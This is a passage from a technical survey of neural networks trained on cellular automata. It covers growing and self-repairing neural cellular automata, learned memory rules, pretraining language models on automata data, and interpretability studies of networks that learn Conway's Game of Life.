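where f is the network and m is 0 or 1, drawn separately for each cell. The weights of the last layer start at zero, so the untrained automaton changes nothing.

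*Neural Cellular Automata Can Respond to Signals* (2023) describes starting the automaton from a seed, a single cell whose colour channels are 0 and whose other channels are all 1. The training program applies the step a random number of times, between 64 and 96, then compares the colours and opacities with the target image. As with Gray's transformers, gradient descent carries the error back through every step. In *A New Kind of Network?*, Spitznagel and Keuper (2026) give pseudocode for this procedure.

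The number of steps has to be large because a cell can affect only its immediate neighbours in one step. A cell 30 places from the seed can't receive any information from it until step 30, and usually receives it later, because about half the cells skip each update.

### Training a pattern to persist and repair itself

If every training run starts from the seed, the error depends only on the grid at steps 64 to 96, so the image can form correctly and then dissolve or keep growing.

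The 2020 remedy is to keep a pool of 1,024 grids. The training program samples a few from the pool, runs them for another 64 to 96 steps, compares them with the target, and puts the results back. An image that was correct after one run therefore has to be correct again after its next run. The program also replaces the worst grid in each batch with a new seed, so the automaton doesn't lose the ability to grow the image.

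Zuo and colleagues trained a version with eight grids per batch, so a grid goes through about eight rounds on average before a seed replaces it. At an average of 80 steps per round, that is about 640 steps of growth, although training backpropagates through at most 96 steps at a time. *CAX* (2024) describes the result as making the target an attractor, a state the automaton returns to from nearby states.

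To teach the automaton to repair damage, the program also erases a circular patch from some of the grids it draws. The target is still the complete image, so the error falls only if the automaton fills in the hole.

Zuo and colleagues compared the three methods on images of a flower and a heart, with ten automata for each method. All 30 matched their target closely at step 96, but they behaved very differently later:

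| Training method | On target at step 4,096 | Damage repaired, flower | Damage repaired, heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 2 of 10 | −46% | −46% |
| Pool | 10 of 10 | −7% | 4% |
| Pool with damage | 10 of 10 | 85% | 99% |

The repair figures are the average reduction, over 80 steps, in the error that the damage caused. A negative figure means the damage got worse. Pool training alone produced persistence but almost no repair.

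Zuo and colleagues also tested whether the random mask matters. With pool training, all ten automata trained with the mask matched the target at step 96, compared with three of ten trained without it. Most of the failures ended as empty grids, which can't recover because of the living mask. But at lower learning rates, all four retrained automata succeeded without the random mask. The ten automata trained with the random mask also kept their image for 4,096 steps after Zuo and colleagues switched it off.

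### Many rules for one outcome

An automaton trained to grow a flower has a correct answer only for the finished image, whereas a convolutional network learning Life has one for every cell at every step. No table gives the right value of a hidden channel at step 20, so the experimenter can't trace a failure to a wrong entry. The 30 automata trained by Zuo and colleagues all passed the same test at step 96, even though they had learned different rules.

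Grattarola and colleagues found a clear example of what such a test can miss. They worked with graph automata, in which each cell can have any number of neighbours, and used a network that adds up the messages a cell receives from them. In one experiment, each cell's state was its position, and the cells had to move from a simple starting arrangement into a given shape, such as a rabbit or a road map. They used a pool of 1,024 states, as in the 2020 model.

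Trained on the error after exactly ten steps, the automaton settled into the target for only one of the five shapes. For the other four, it learned to oscillate, approaching the target and moving away again. With 20 steps, it still oscillated for two of the five. When the number of steps was chosen at random between 10 and 20, it settled into the target for all five.

When the interval is fixed at ten steps, the age of every grid in the pool is a multiple of ten, so the error never depends on the steps in between. A rule that reaches the target at steps 10, 20 and 30 and leaves it at other times scores as well as one that stays there. This can't be the whole explanation, because some of the oscillations had a different period.

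### Learned rules that a person can check

In the same study, Grattarola and colleagues also trained a network on a rule that was known in advance. They scattered 1,000 points at random, divided the plane into one cell around each point, and gave each cell the state 0 or 1. A cell switches state if more than 42% of its neighbours are 1, and otherwise stays the same. The network soon predicted every cell correctly on new random grids, and its long rollouts eventually had the same statistics as those of the true rule.

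They also trained a much smaller network for this rule and published its weights, which are simple enough to check by hand. Let s be the cell's state and d the share of its neighbours that are 1. The two hidden units compute

u = ReLU(2.63d − 1.98s − 0.46)

v = ReLU(1.64s − 2.80d + 0.17)

and the cell's next state is 1 if u + v is greater than 2.1/3.3, or about 0.636. If the cell is 0, v is never above 0.17, and u alone passes the cut-off once d is above 0.417. If the cell is 1, u is never above 0.19, and v stays above the cut-off until d reaches 0.419. The network therefore switches a cell at almost exactly the right density. No cell with 30 or fewer neighbours can have a density that falls in the small gap between these thresholds and 0.42, so the network is right for all such cells. Cells in a random mosaic like this one have about six neighbours on average.

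This kind of check is harder when states are continuous. Grattarola and colleagues also trained a network to imitate Boids, a program that simulates a flock of birds. The network's error on a single step was about one in ten million, but the errors accumulated until its birds followed different paths from the program's. The researchers could therefore compare only overall statistics of the flocks, which were similar.

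### Whether logic gates make a learned rule readable

*Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, by Mordvintsev and three colleagues at Google, uses networks of logic gates. After training, the rule is an ordinary digital circuit, and anyone can look up what each gate does, so it might seem easier to check.

That doesn't make the whole circuit easy to understand. The one that learned Life has 336 active gates. A circuit designed by hand needs only 26:

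- **Adding the eight neighbours in binary takes 17 gates.** Three full adders use five gates each and a half adder uses two. They produce one bit worth 1 and four bits worth 2.
- **Checking for two or three live neighbours takes seven gates.** The number of live neighbours is two or three when exactly one of the four bits worth 2 is on.
- **Finishing the rule takes two gates.** The cell will be alive if that check succeeds and either the bit worth 1 or the centre cell is on.

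The learned circuit is about 13 times as large. Some of the gates counted as active may have no effect on the output. The paper includes a diagram of the circuit but doesn't show which gates count neighbours, or whether any do. The circuit is correct on all 512 patterns, but how it works is still unexplained.

The paper's other circuits had to produce an image and had no known rule to copy. The simplest made a checkerboard of 2 by 2 squares on a 16 by 16 grid. Each cell had eight bits, the grid started in a random state, and the error depended on only one bit of each cell after 20 steps. The learned circuit had 22 active gates, and after the researchers removed those with no connection to the output, five were left.

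This learned rule has five gates with two inputs each, few enough for a person to follow gate by gate. The gates can read at most ten bits, so a table with at most 1,024 lines would describe everything they do. A table for the full input of nine cells with eight bits each would need 2^72 lines.

However, even a short rule can have unknown outcomes, and the grid has 2^2048 possible starting states, far too many to test. The researchers instead tried the circuit under new conditions. It still made a checkerboard on a grid four times as wide when they ran it for four times as many steps. It also repaired areas that they had temporarily disabled, although it hadn't been trained on damage. This is probably because it had learned from random starting grids to build a checkerboard from any mixture of 0s and 1s, and a damaged checkerboard is already partly correct.

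More irregular images needed larger circuits. An outline of a lizard took 577 active gates, and a grid of coloured stripes took 465. The paper suggests that circuit size follows the complexity of the image, but three images are little evidence, especially since the number of bits per cell also varied (8, 128 and 64). The paper also reports that training was often numerically unstable and required a lot of tuning.

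### Searching for rules that store a memory

Learned rules are especially useful when the experimenter can turn them into complete tables and study them without the network. *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata* (Pajouheshgar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) does this with automata that store a single bit. If most of the cells start in the same state, either 1 or −1, most should still be in that state much later, even though random noise keeps changing some of them.

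The noise can also favour one state, in which case a patch of wrong cells tends to grow and the rule has to shrink large patches quickly. A rule counts as a robust memory if, for low enough noise, the time until it loses its stored bit grows without limit as the grid gets larger.

The best-known example is Toom's rule, in which each cell takes the majority state among itself, the cell above it and the cell to its right. Pajouheshgar and colleagues proved that when all cells update at once, a majority vote within a 3 by 3 block is a robust memory exactly when a half-turn about a cell always changes the shape of the voting region. Toom's rule meets this condition because its voting region is L-shaped, but a vote among all nine cells does not.

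One direction of the proof uses symmetry. Consider a voting region with half-turn symmetry and a straight boundary between a region of 1s and a region of −1s. Rotating the picture by 180 degrees and swapping the two states leaves both the picture and the rule unchanged. If the 1s advanced, the −1s would therefore have to advance too, which is impossible. So the boundary can't move, and some large patches of errors never shrink. For the other direction, Pajouheshgar and colleagues showed that votes without this symmetry always remove a finite patch. They then used an older theorem by Toom, which covers every monotonic rule that removes patches of both states. A rule is monotonic if changing some of its inputs from −1 to 1 can never change the output from 1 to −1.

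Because random rule tables almost never work, the search for memories that are not majority votes used trained neural cellular automata. The network had 128 hidden units and stored one number per cell, with no hidden channels. In training, it ran for one to eight noisy steps from grids that contained large patches of errors, and the loss was the distance between the cells and their correct state.

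After training, Pajouheshgar and colleagues gave the network all 512 patterns of 1s and −1s and recorded the sign of each output. This produced an ordinary rule table, which they tested without the network. The test was necessary because the network had trained on continuous values, and rounding can change what a rule does.

Of 1,000 training runs, 37 produced robust memories. None of these 37 rules was a majority vote or treated the two states symmetrically. Most of the failed runs produced rules that behaved much like a majority vote with half-turn symmetry, the type that the theorem excludes. The 37 rules also kept working when cells updated at random times, although the cells had always updated together during training.

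The theorem doesn't cover the learned rules, so the evidence that they are robust comes mainly from simulations. With cells updating at random times and noise that favoured neither state, two of the learned rules kept the bit up to noise levels of about 22% and 26%, compared with about 14% for Toom's rule. But 31 of the 37 learned rules are monotonic, so Toom's theorem could apply to them if someone proved that they remove every finite patch of errors.

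One of the other six unexpectedly needs noise to become a memory. Without noise, small islands of −1 survive indefinitely among the 1s, but they disappear under a moderate amount of noise that favours 1. Toom's theorem could not have led anyone to this rule, because it applies only to rules that remove errors without noise.

Because the learned rules are explicit tables, Pajouheshgar and colleagues could also test how much the individual lines matter. They changed random lines and checked whether the rule could still shrink patches of both states. For two of the learned rules, they had to change at least 50 of the 512 lines before half of the altered rules failed. Many different tables can therefore store a bit, and training produces one of them.

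### Automata as training data for language models

Some researchers train language models on automata to see whether what the models learn helps with other tasks. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained separate copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, each on a different elementary rule. Each token was a row of 100 cells, and the model predicted the row one or five steps later. The researchers then froze each model and trained only new input and output layers for puzzles with changing shapes and for predicting moves in chess games.

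Models trained on rules with complicated behaviour generally did better than those trained on rules that soon become uniform or repetitive. But some chaotic rules, including Rules 105 and 150, led to poor results on the harder puzzles and on chess. Zhang and colleagues concluded that there is a "sweet spot" of complexity, and conjectured that "creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity".

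The experiment doesn't support such a broad conjecture. Zhang and colleagues ran each rule for 1,000 steps and took training samples from random parts of the rollout. If a rule makes the row uniform after a few steps, nearly all its samples contain the same row repeated, and the model has almost nothing to learn, which may explain the poor results for simple rules. Rules 105 and 150 are also predictable, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that such rules are "too random to predict". One step of either takes only two exclusive-or operations per cell, plus an inversion for Rule 105. Transformers often have trouble learning Rule 150, so the models trained on these rules may have transferred little because they hadn't learned the rules well.

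Zhang and colleagues also found that models trained on more complex rules attended more to the last ten rows, although the next row depends only on the current one. They took this as a sign of more sophisticated solutions, but they didn't test whether removing attention to earlier rows changed the predictions. The attention may also have a simpler explanation. If the samples came from wider rows, each end cell had a neighbour outside the sample, and earlier rows could help the model infer its state.

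### A larger test with text and code

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used far more varied automata and then trained the whole model on language. Their automata are neural only in that a small, untrained network computes each update. Each sequence came from a new network with random, fixed weights, so each followed a different rule.

Each grid had 12 by 12 cells, and each cell had ten possible states. To exclude very regular behaviour, Lee and colleagues compressed each rollout with the file-compression program gzip and kept those that still took up more than half their original size. They divided each grid into 2 by 2 blocks, which have 10,000 possible patterns, and made each pattern a token. A sequence of 2,048 tokens holds about 53 grids.

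They trained language models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters on 164 million of these tokens, then replaced the input and output layers and trained the models on ordinary text, mathematics or code. For comparison, other models began with nested brackets, with one of two collections of web text, or with no first stage at all. All the first stages had the same number of tokens. The results, averaged over four runs, were:

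| First stage | Web text | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 8.11 | 1.92 |
| Automata | 13.82 | 7.70 | 1.84 |
| Nested brackets | 14.36 | 7.91 | 1.85 |
| Web text (C4) | 14.69 | 8.14 | 1.89 |
| Educational web text (FineWeb-Edu) | 14.66 | 8.16 | 1.89 |

These numbers are perplexities, and lower is better. A perplexity of 14 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. Training on automata first reduced perplexity by 4% to 6%. Models trained this way also reached the final perplexity of an ordinary model up to 1.6 times as fast, even counting the training on automata.

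The 164 million tokens of text unsurprisingly made little difference, since the models went on to train on billions more. The web-text models, for example, saw another 9 billion, so the first stage added less than 2%. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried a first stage with 1.6 billion tokens of text and let the model keep its input and output layers. Training first on automata still gave a perplexity about 5% lower than training first on text.

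Gains on reasoning tests were smaller and less consistent. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the share the model solved on its first attempt rose from 3.8% to 4.4%, and the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On BigBench-Lite, a mixed collection of tasks, the score for four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, but the score for a single attempt fell from 15.4% to 15.0%.

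The best level of complexity depended on the later task. Less compressible automata helped most with web text, while those in a middle range of compressibility helped most with code. Lee and colleagues also found that adding more data kept helping when the automata had two states, but the benefit levelled off with 10 or 15.

### What the models carry over to language

Lee and colleagues tested which parts of the network are responsible for the benefit. After the automaton stage, they reset selected parts to new random weights and then trained on language as usual. Resetting the attention layers did the most harm. For web text, resetting the feedforward layers helped, which suggests that these layers had learned details specific to automata. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), which uses data from simple algorithms and cellular automata, also reports that transferring only certain layers sometimes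 increases the gain.

The benefit of the first stage depends on the particular arrangement of the weights, not just on their overall scale. Lee and colleagues tested this by giving new models random weights with the same basic statistics as the trained ones. In a model with 400 million parameters, this reduced perplexity only from 17.83 to 17.77, compared with 16.32 for the full automaton stage. A published method for setting attention weights without training reached 17.81.

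Lee and colleagues suggest that the models learn to infer a hidden rule from context and that this helps with language. As evidence, they counted the attention heads that behave like induction heads on repeated random sequences. Models trained on automata had 22 times as many as untrained models. The researchers set the cut-off so that about 1% of heads in untrained models would pass, which means roughly a fifth passed in the trained models.

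That is a large change, but training on text also produces induction heads, so the change can't explain why automata worked better than text. Lee and colleagues compared the trained models only with untrained ones and didn't remove the heads to see whether the advantage on language disappeared.

It is also unclear how much rule inference the automata require. With ten states and a 3 by 3 neighbourhood, there are a billion possible patterns, but a sequence of 53 grids contains only about 7,500 examples, so a spatial induction head would rarely find an exact match for an unfamiliar pattern. Because a small network generated the rule, similar patterns often have the same result, and the model could exploit this. Or it could simply copy the parts of the grid that stay the same or repeat. Both would lower the loss on automata, but only the first involves inferring the rule. Lee and colleagues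 know the exact rule behind every sequence, yet they judge the models mainly by performance on language, which can't distinguish the two.

They also did not include a first stage of training on random tokens, which would show how much of the benefit comes from training on anything at all. Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues included one in a smaller experiment (*Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, 2026). They trained GPT-2 models first on automata, music, artificial grammars, protein sequences or random numbers, and then on a mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese. Their automata were one-dimensional, with three-cell neighbourhoods and about 1,820 rules.

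Automata with 16 states lowered the loss on language, though music and grammars lowered it more. Automata with 256 states helped early on, but the advantage disappeared after 220 million tokens of language. Random numbers gave a small but consistent improvement, so part of the benefit from automata may not come from their rules.

English Wikipedia did much better than any of these, the opposite of what Lee and colleagues found for text. The results may differ because Veitsman and colleagues had far less language data, so additional text helped more. Their automata also came from far fewer rules, which may have made them less useful.

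Attention weights changed less during language training in models first trained on music, grammars or 16-state automata than in models with random starting weights. Across the different kinds of initial training, smaller changes went with lower losses. Veitsman and colleagues take this to mean that initial training moves the weights closer to values that work for language. But the size of the change doesn't show what the weights compute, which the researchers leave to future work.

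Lower loss also brought little improvement on tests of grammar, reading comprehension and knowledge. The 16-state automata raised the average score by an estimated 0.4 percentage points without further training on the tasks and 0.7 points with it. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. English Wikipedia raised the average score by 1.2 and 1.3 points, respectively.

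## What has been found inside trained networks

Researchers have to examine a trained network's internal activity to find out what it does, because the hand-built networks for Life and other rules are evidence only of what a network could do. Few have done this for networks trained on a single automaton. Gilpin ran the largest study, training 2,560 convolutional networks on randomly generated rules.

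He started with the rule that sends all 512 patterns to 0. He then switched randomly chosen patterns to 1, one at a time, until every pattern led to 1, and trained a network on each rule along the way. He did this five times, in different random orders. The networks were the wide 12-layer ones described earlier, with 100 filters per layer. He trained each one until it predicted every cell of a validation set correctly, so differences inside the networks can't be due to some having learned their rules better than others.

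### Rule entropy

Gilpin wanted to know whether simpler rules lead to different internal activity. He measured both the rules and the activity with entropy, which is

−Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each one. Eight equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 3 bits, 512 have 9 bits, and a single certain outcome has 0 bits.

To find a rule's entropy, Gilpin started with a grid on which all neighbourhood patterns were equally common, applied the rule once, and calculated the entropy of the patterns in the result. The same calculation for four elementary rules gives:

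| Rule | Patterns after one step | Rule entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 0 (always 0) | Only 000 | 0 bits |
| Rule 128 (1 only after 111) | 000 in three quarters of cases, never 101 | 1.44 bits |
| Rule 150 | All eight equally common | 3 bits |
| Rule 204 (copies the centre cell) | All eight equally common | 3 bits |

For a 3 by 3 neighbourhood, rule entropy is 0 when every line of the table is 0, rises to about 9 bits when half the lines are 1, and falls back to 0 when every line is 1.

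This measure mainly reflects how evenly a table is divided between 0s and 1s. Rule 204 therefore has the same entropy as Rule 150, even though it only copies each cell, which is about the easiest thing a network could learn. Gilpin's random tables had little other structure, so a "simple" rule in his results is one with a lopsided table.

### Layer entropy

Gilpin then fed each trained network all 512 patterns and recorded which units were active, meaning they had nonzero output. In a small network with three layers of three units, one pattern might give 010, 000, 011, where each group of digits is a layer and each 1 is an active unit.

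The entropy of a layer depends on how many different activity patterns it produces and how often each occurs. A layer that responds differently to all 512 neighbourhood patterns has an entropy of 9 bits, and one that merges them into 256 pairs has 8 bits. A network that halves the number of distinct activity patterns at every layer therefore loses 1 bit per layer, while one that matches every input to its own template stays at 9 bits throughout.

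The trained networks fell between these extremes. Entropy stayed near 9 bits in the early layers and declined in later ones. It declined most for low-entropy rules, whose networks resembled a search that merges patterns layer by layer. Networks for high-entropy rules merged less and were closer to template matching. This relationship held in every layer and became clearer with depth.

However, layer entropy can't always tell template matching from other methods. Gilpin's prediction of 9 bits assumes a separate activity pattern for every input, but his template construction needs filters only for patterns that lead to a live cell. All the others leave every filter off, which merges them at once. The first layers of his two hand-built designs for Life would give:

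| Network for Life | Distinct activity patterns | Layer entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Counts live neighbours with five filters | 10 | 3.0 bits |
| Matches 140 templates | 141 | 2.8 bits |

These networks work in completely different ways, but their layer entropies are almost the same.

Lopsided rules would also lower the entropy of a network that used only templates. The template layer would have 5 bits of entropy with 256 live lines in the table, but only 0.2 bits with ten. The relationship between rule entropy and layer entropy is therefore weak evidence that networks search for simple rules and use templates for complex ones. The gradual decline in entropy from layer to layer is better evidence of a search, since templates would merge all the dead patterns in the first layer. A list of the patterns merged in each layer would be better still, because it could show whether networks group patterns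 by some feature, such as the number of live neighbours.

Gilpin also looked for units that specialise. He added up the entropies of the individual units in a layer and subtracted the entropy of the whole layer, which gives zero if the units vary independently. The difference was large in early layers and smaller in later ones. He took the decline as a sign that later units respond to features that many patterns share, such as the state of a particular neighbour. But the entropies of 100 units can add up to 100 bits, while the entropy of the whole layer can't exceed 9 bits. The difference will therefore be large in any layer with many active units, and the decline may only mean that fewer units were active in later layers.

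Gilpin's main results held up well when he changed the networks and their training. He doubled both the number of layers and the number of filters, and separately tried a different optimizer and loss function. The internal activity was nearly the same each time.

In narrow networks, by contrast, the error stayed level for long stretches and then dropped sharply, and training didn't always find the whole rule. When it did, Gilpin found no apparent pattern in the layer entropies. We can therefore learn little from his results about minimal networks like the ones Springer and Kenyon trained.

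### Distinctions that the rule does not need

Gilpin also calculated the total entropy by treating the activity of all 12 layers as one long pattern. It was close to 9 bits in every network, so each of the 512 neighbourhoods produced its own combination of active units across the network.

The trained networks kept all 512 patterns apart even for the rule that sends every pattern to 0, where no difference between patterns affects the right answer. A network can follow that rule with all its weights and biases set to zero, which would give a total entropy of 0 bits.

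Gilpin attributes this to gradient descent, because early layers produce distinct activity patterns that training never merges. The random starting weights may be enough to create these distinct patterns. The hardest inputs to separate are nine live cells and eight live cells. If the weights come from a normal distribution and the biases are zero, a random filter has about an 11% chance of being active for one and not the other. The chance that none of 100 filters separates them is about 1 in 90,000. A first layer of this size should therefore have 9 bits of entropy before training, and training on an all-zero rule creates no pressure to reduce that entropy. Penalising large weights and switching off random units during training (dropout) both discourage unnecessary complexity, and both did reduce the total entropy.

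The activity of a network trained on the all-zero rule identifies the whole neighbourhood, so a flexible enough probe could recover the number of live neighbours from it, even though the network's output doesn't depend on that number. A probe that succeeds on a network trained on Life could likewise be reading information that the random starting weights happened to preserve. Running the same probe on an untrained network would show how much of its success comes from training.

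### A transformer that learned Life

In 2025, a programmer who posts as montebicyclelo published an experiment titled "Transformer neural net learns to run Conway's Game of Life just from examples". The transformer learned Life from random boards of up to 16 by 16 cells, each paired with its next state. Readers raised objections on the news site frontpage, and the author replied there.

The author claimed that the transformer had learned to carry out Life's rule, rather than to predict the most likely next state from statistics. There were three main pieces of evidence:

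- **Attention.** The author made an attention matrix by hand in which each cell attends only to its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, which does the same job as a 3 by 3 convolution. The trained transformer's attention looked very similar.
- **Probes.** After the attention layer, linear probes could read both the number of live neighbours and the cell's previous state.
- **Accuracy.** The author treated training as complete once the transformer had predicted 1,024 batches perfectly and run 100 games for 100 steps without a mistake.

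The attention and probe results are not independent. Equal attention to the nine cells of a neighbourhood gives the average of their states. Multiplying that average by nine and subtracting the cell's own state, which its token keeps, gives the number of live neighbours. Once the attention has this form, the probe should succeed whether or not later layers use the count.

One reader, constantcrying, objected that the attention matrix is only part of the network. The later layers also have learned weights, and the author hadn't shown that these apply the birth and survival rules correctly. The reader added that if the attention pattern proved this, there would have been no need to test the transformer on whole games.

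The author replied that the transformer could hardly be doing anything else, since it made no mistakes on boards it had never seen. Another reader, gwern, asked the author to check every 3 by 3 pattern, because a small numerical error might affect just one.

The author then tested 10,000 games of 100 steps and again found no mistakes. If half the cells were alive at the start, the first steps alone would have included each of the 512 patterns about 5,000 times, so an error that depends only on the neighbourhood would almost certainly have appeared.

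It remains uncertain whether cells outside the neighbourhood affect the network's predictions. The author acknowledged that learned attention only approximates a 3 by 3 convolution. The attention each neighbour receives can change with the cell's position and the states of distant cells, so checking all 512 neighbourhood patterns isn't enough. A complete check would have to cover all 2^256 possible 16 by 16 boards. The random games contain many half-full and sparse boards but few very dense ones. Such a gap can matter, because the early version of LifeGPT did well on half-full boards and badly on some sparse ones.

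The author could do the 512 checks on a second version, which used the hand-made attention matrix and learned only the other weights, and it passed them all. This shows that the rest of the network can learn Life when it receives exact information about each neighbourhood, but it doesn't prove that the first version learned Life.

Putting the hand-made matrix into the first version without retraining it, then repeating the 512 checks, would narrow the doubt. If that version passed, its later layers would apply Life correctly to exact neighbourhoods, and only the approximation in the attention would remain in question.

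Checking that approximation may not require testing all 2^256 boards either. Before the first attention layer, each token depends only on its cell's position and state, so a 16 by 16 board has 512 possible tokens. From these, a computer could calculate the most attention a cell can give to cells outside its neighbourhood, and how unequally it can divide the rest. If the network has only one attention layer and its later layers still give the right output in the worst case, the network is correct on every board.

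Readers also pointed out that the transformer has a separate learned position vector for each cell, so what it learned is limited to one board size. This criticism is separate from the claim that it gets the rule wrong on that board.

### Why attention can fall into place suddenly

The transformer's error stayed almost level for much of training, then fell quickly once part of the attention matrix was in place. The author said training depended heavily on the random starting weights and on settings such as the learning rate.

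This may be because the two parts of the solution depend on each other. When attention is spread over the whole board, every cell receives roughly the same average, so the later layers have almost nothing from which to learn the rule. Until those layers have learned some of the rule, they provide little guidance about where the attention should go.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links sudden improvements in language models to the learning of attention patterns, which larger models learn faster and more reliably. Natural language has no single correct attention pattern to compare with, so the study also trained transformers on cellular automata. Each example paired a random starting state with its successor under either a single fixed rule or one of several.

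An automaton's rule determines which cells a network needs, but not how the network collects their states. A transformer with several layers could pass a neighbour's state through a third cell, so an attention pattern that differs from the neighbourhood is not necessarily a mistake.

### Neighbour counts that probes did not find

In *Interfere*, the programmer plugyawn studied a much larger transformer, with 25 million parameters in eight layers. Its task was to produce the next board from the current board and 18 bits that specified a variant of Life, one for each combination of a cell's state and number of live neighbours.

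In the first two layers, about five of the eight attention heads attended mostly to nearby cells. By the last layer, this local attention had largely disappeared. The direction of greatest variation in the early layers' activity separated live cells from dead ones.

The probes worked less well than plugyawn had expected. The transformer did not cleanly encode the exact number of live neighbours, and later layers weren't consistently easier to probe than earlier ones. plugyawn suggests that this fits Life's rules, which depend more on thresholds than on exact counts.

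That explanation works for ordinary Life, where the first layer of Springer and Kenyon's hand-set network doesn't distinguish dead cells with zero, one or two live neighbours. It works less well for a network that has to follow many variants. If one variant brings a dead cell to life when it has six live neighbours but not when it has five or seven, the network has to distinguish six from both. A network that can follow any of the 18-bit rules has to distinguish all nine neighbour counts.

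The transformer might store the counts in a form that a linear probe can't read, or collect the neighbours over several layers so that no single layer holds the total. Or it might have learned only the variants in its training data. Good predictions alone can't rule this out, since plugyawn describes the model as trained to "near-perfect overfitting".

plugyawn reports no causal interventions, whereas Kazemian and colleagues blocked attention to chosen cells and Gray removed whole layers. Blocking attention to nearby cells in the first two layers would be a good place to start. If predictions survived, the local heads would not be necessary, however closely their attention matches the neighbourhood.

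### Attention to earlier rows

A different problem affects Zhang and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 models trained on more complex rules attended more to the last ten of their 60 input rows. The correlation between complexity and attention to these ten rows was 0.66. They also took low attention to these rows as a sign that models trained on simple rules had learned a trivial solution that doesn't use the history.

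But the last ten rows include the current row, which is the only one the rule requires, so more attention to these ten rows could partly mean more attention to the current one. Attention weights also add to 1, so when a model gives little attention to the last ten rows, as happened with the uniform Rule 168, it is not ignoring the history, because the rest of its attention goes to older rows.

A simpler explanation is that attention depends on what the rows contain. Once a rule has made every row the same, the model gains little by attending to one row over another. If it divides its attention equally among 60 rows, the last ten receive only a sixth of it. Under a complex rule, the rows differ, and the model can focus on particular ones. The average also covers all layers and heads, so it could hide a few heads that contribute most to the model's predictions.

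Rule 179 is easier to interpret. Its rollouts soon alternate between two rows, and the model attended to every other row. The row two steps before the target is identical to it, so the model could predict correctly by copying. Changing one of those earlier rows while keeping the current row the same would test this, because a model that applied Rule 179 to the current row would not change its prediction.

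### Tracing mistakes to their cause

Guo and Liu plausibly attribute their small transformer's mistakes at the edges of the board to its rotary positions, which run along the flattened sequence and can't indicate where a row wraps around. They note that this is a limit on what the position encoding can express, and they did not locate a mechanism for the errors in the trained network.

They had also predicted, before running the experiment, that a two-dimensional encoding with the board's period of eight cells would do better than the other two-dimensional encodings, but it didn't. Even with deliberately wrong periods, the transformer completed at least 99.4% of rollouts. It needed separate information about rows and columns, but apparently not an encoding that matched how the board wraps around.

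Another of their networks, a convolutional one, inferred rules it had not seen in training. Its design made it possible to find the faulty part. It had one set of detectors for the 18 combinations of a cell's state and neighbour count, and another for each combination paired with its outcome on the next board. The network tallied the outcomes and then looked up the combination for the cell it had to predict.

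The network completed every test rollout when its detectors were set by hand, and averaged 99.7% when they were learned. Guo and Liu found that every imperfect run lacked a working detector for one of the two rarest combinations, each of which made up about 0.2% of cells. More training, a wider network and larger batches did not fix this.

Identifying the missing detector is more informative than the accuracy score because it shows what training failed to learn. It is also easier than finding a fault in an ordinary transformer, because the experimenters had decided in advance what each detector should do. To confirm that the missing detector caused all the remaining errors, they could copy a hand-set version into a failed network and check whether the network's rollouts became perfect.

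## Testing interpretability methods against a known rule

Researchers studying an ordinary trained network have no list like Guo and Liu's of what each part should do. But if the network follows a known rule, they can check at least some of an interpretability method's results against that rule, which tests the method as well as the network.

The order of the steps matters in such a test:

1. Verify the function. Run the network on every neighbourhood pattern, and make sure that cells outside the neighbourhood can't change the output.
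2. State a candidate mechanism, including which parts of the network carry which quantities. Write down at least one rival that would give the same outputs.
3. Predict what each candidate implies for a set of causal interventions, including some that should change nothing. Only then carry them out.
4. Apply the same method to the raw input, to an untrained network, and to randomly chosen parts of the same size.
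5. Count false findings as well as missed ones. A method that reports every part of the network will never miss anything.

Barez and colleagues recommend similar interventions and random comparisons for interpretability research in general.

Knowing the rule settles part of step 5 even when nobody knows the network's mechanism. In Life, each of the nine cells affects the output in at least some patterns, so a method that finds no influence from the centre cell has missed something. Conversely, if a network has learned the rule that sends every pattern to 0, its output depends on none of the cells, so any quantity a method identifies as a cause of the output is a false finding.

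### A probe that finds a count

The 25-parameter Life network that Springer and Kenyon set by hand is a good example because its mechanism is known. For each cell, the first layer outputs A = ReLU(N + C/10 − 3) and B = ReLU(T − 2), where N is the number of live neighbours, C is the centre cell's state, and T = N + C. Suppose a researcher who doesn't know the weights wants to find out whether this layer counts live cells.

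A linear probe would make it look as if it does. When T is at least 2, B is T − 2, so a probe that adds 2 to B gives the right total. With zero or one live cell, A and B are both 0, as they are with two, so the probe wrongly gives a total of two. This happens for 1 + 9 = 10 of the 512 patterns, and the probe is right on the other 502, or 98%. A more complicated probe couldn't do better, because A and B are the same for all 46 patterns with zero, one or two live cells. The best guess for those patterns is two, which is right for 36 of them.

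That score depends heavily on the boards the researcher uses:

| Share of cells alive | Always guessing the most common total | Probe fitted to half-full boards | Best possible decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.6% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 0.38 | 26.2% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| 0.1 | 38.7% | 22.5% | 44.0% |

When a tenth of the cells are alive, about 95% of neighbourhoods have two live cells or fewer, and the network's first layer can't tell these counts apart. The network still follows Life perfectly at every density, because a cell is always dead at the next step if its neighbourhood, including the cell itself, has two live cells or fewer. A researcher who tested only half-full boards could easily conclude that the network counts every live cell.

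The 46 indistinguishable patterns are also useful for testing other methods. If a method correctly reports that one neighbourhood is empty and another has two live cells, that information can't have come from the first layer. Barez and colleagues describe a fault of this kind in systems that use a language model to describe a network's internal activity, where the system may reconstruct the original input and base its explanation on that.

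### What the controls add

A linear probe would recover the total T even more accurately from the raw input than from the first layer. It would be right every time, because T is the sum of the nine input cells.

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose counting a representation as learned only if the same simple type of probe fails on the raw input. The total number of live cells can't meet this condition in any network for Life, even one like Gilpin's that counts live neighbours explicitly, because the total is always a simple sum of the inputs. The condition prevents researchers from claiming too much, but it can't show that a network doesn't count.

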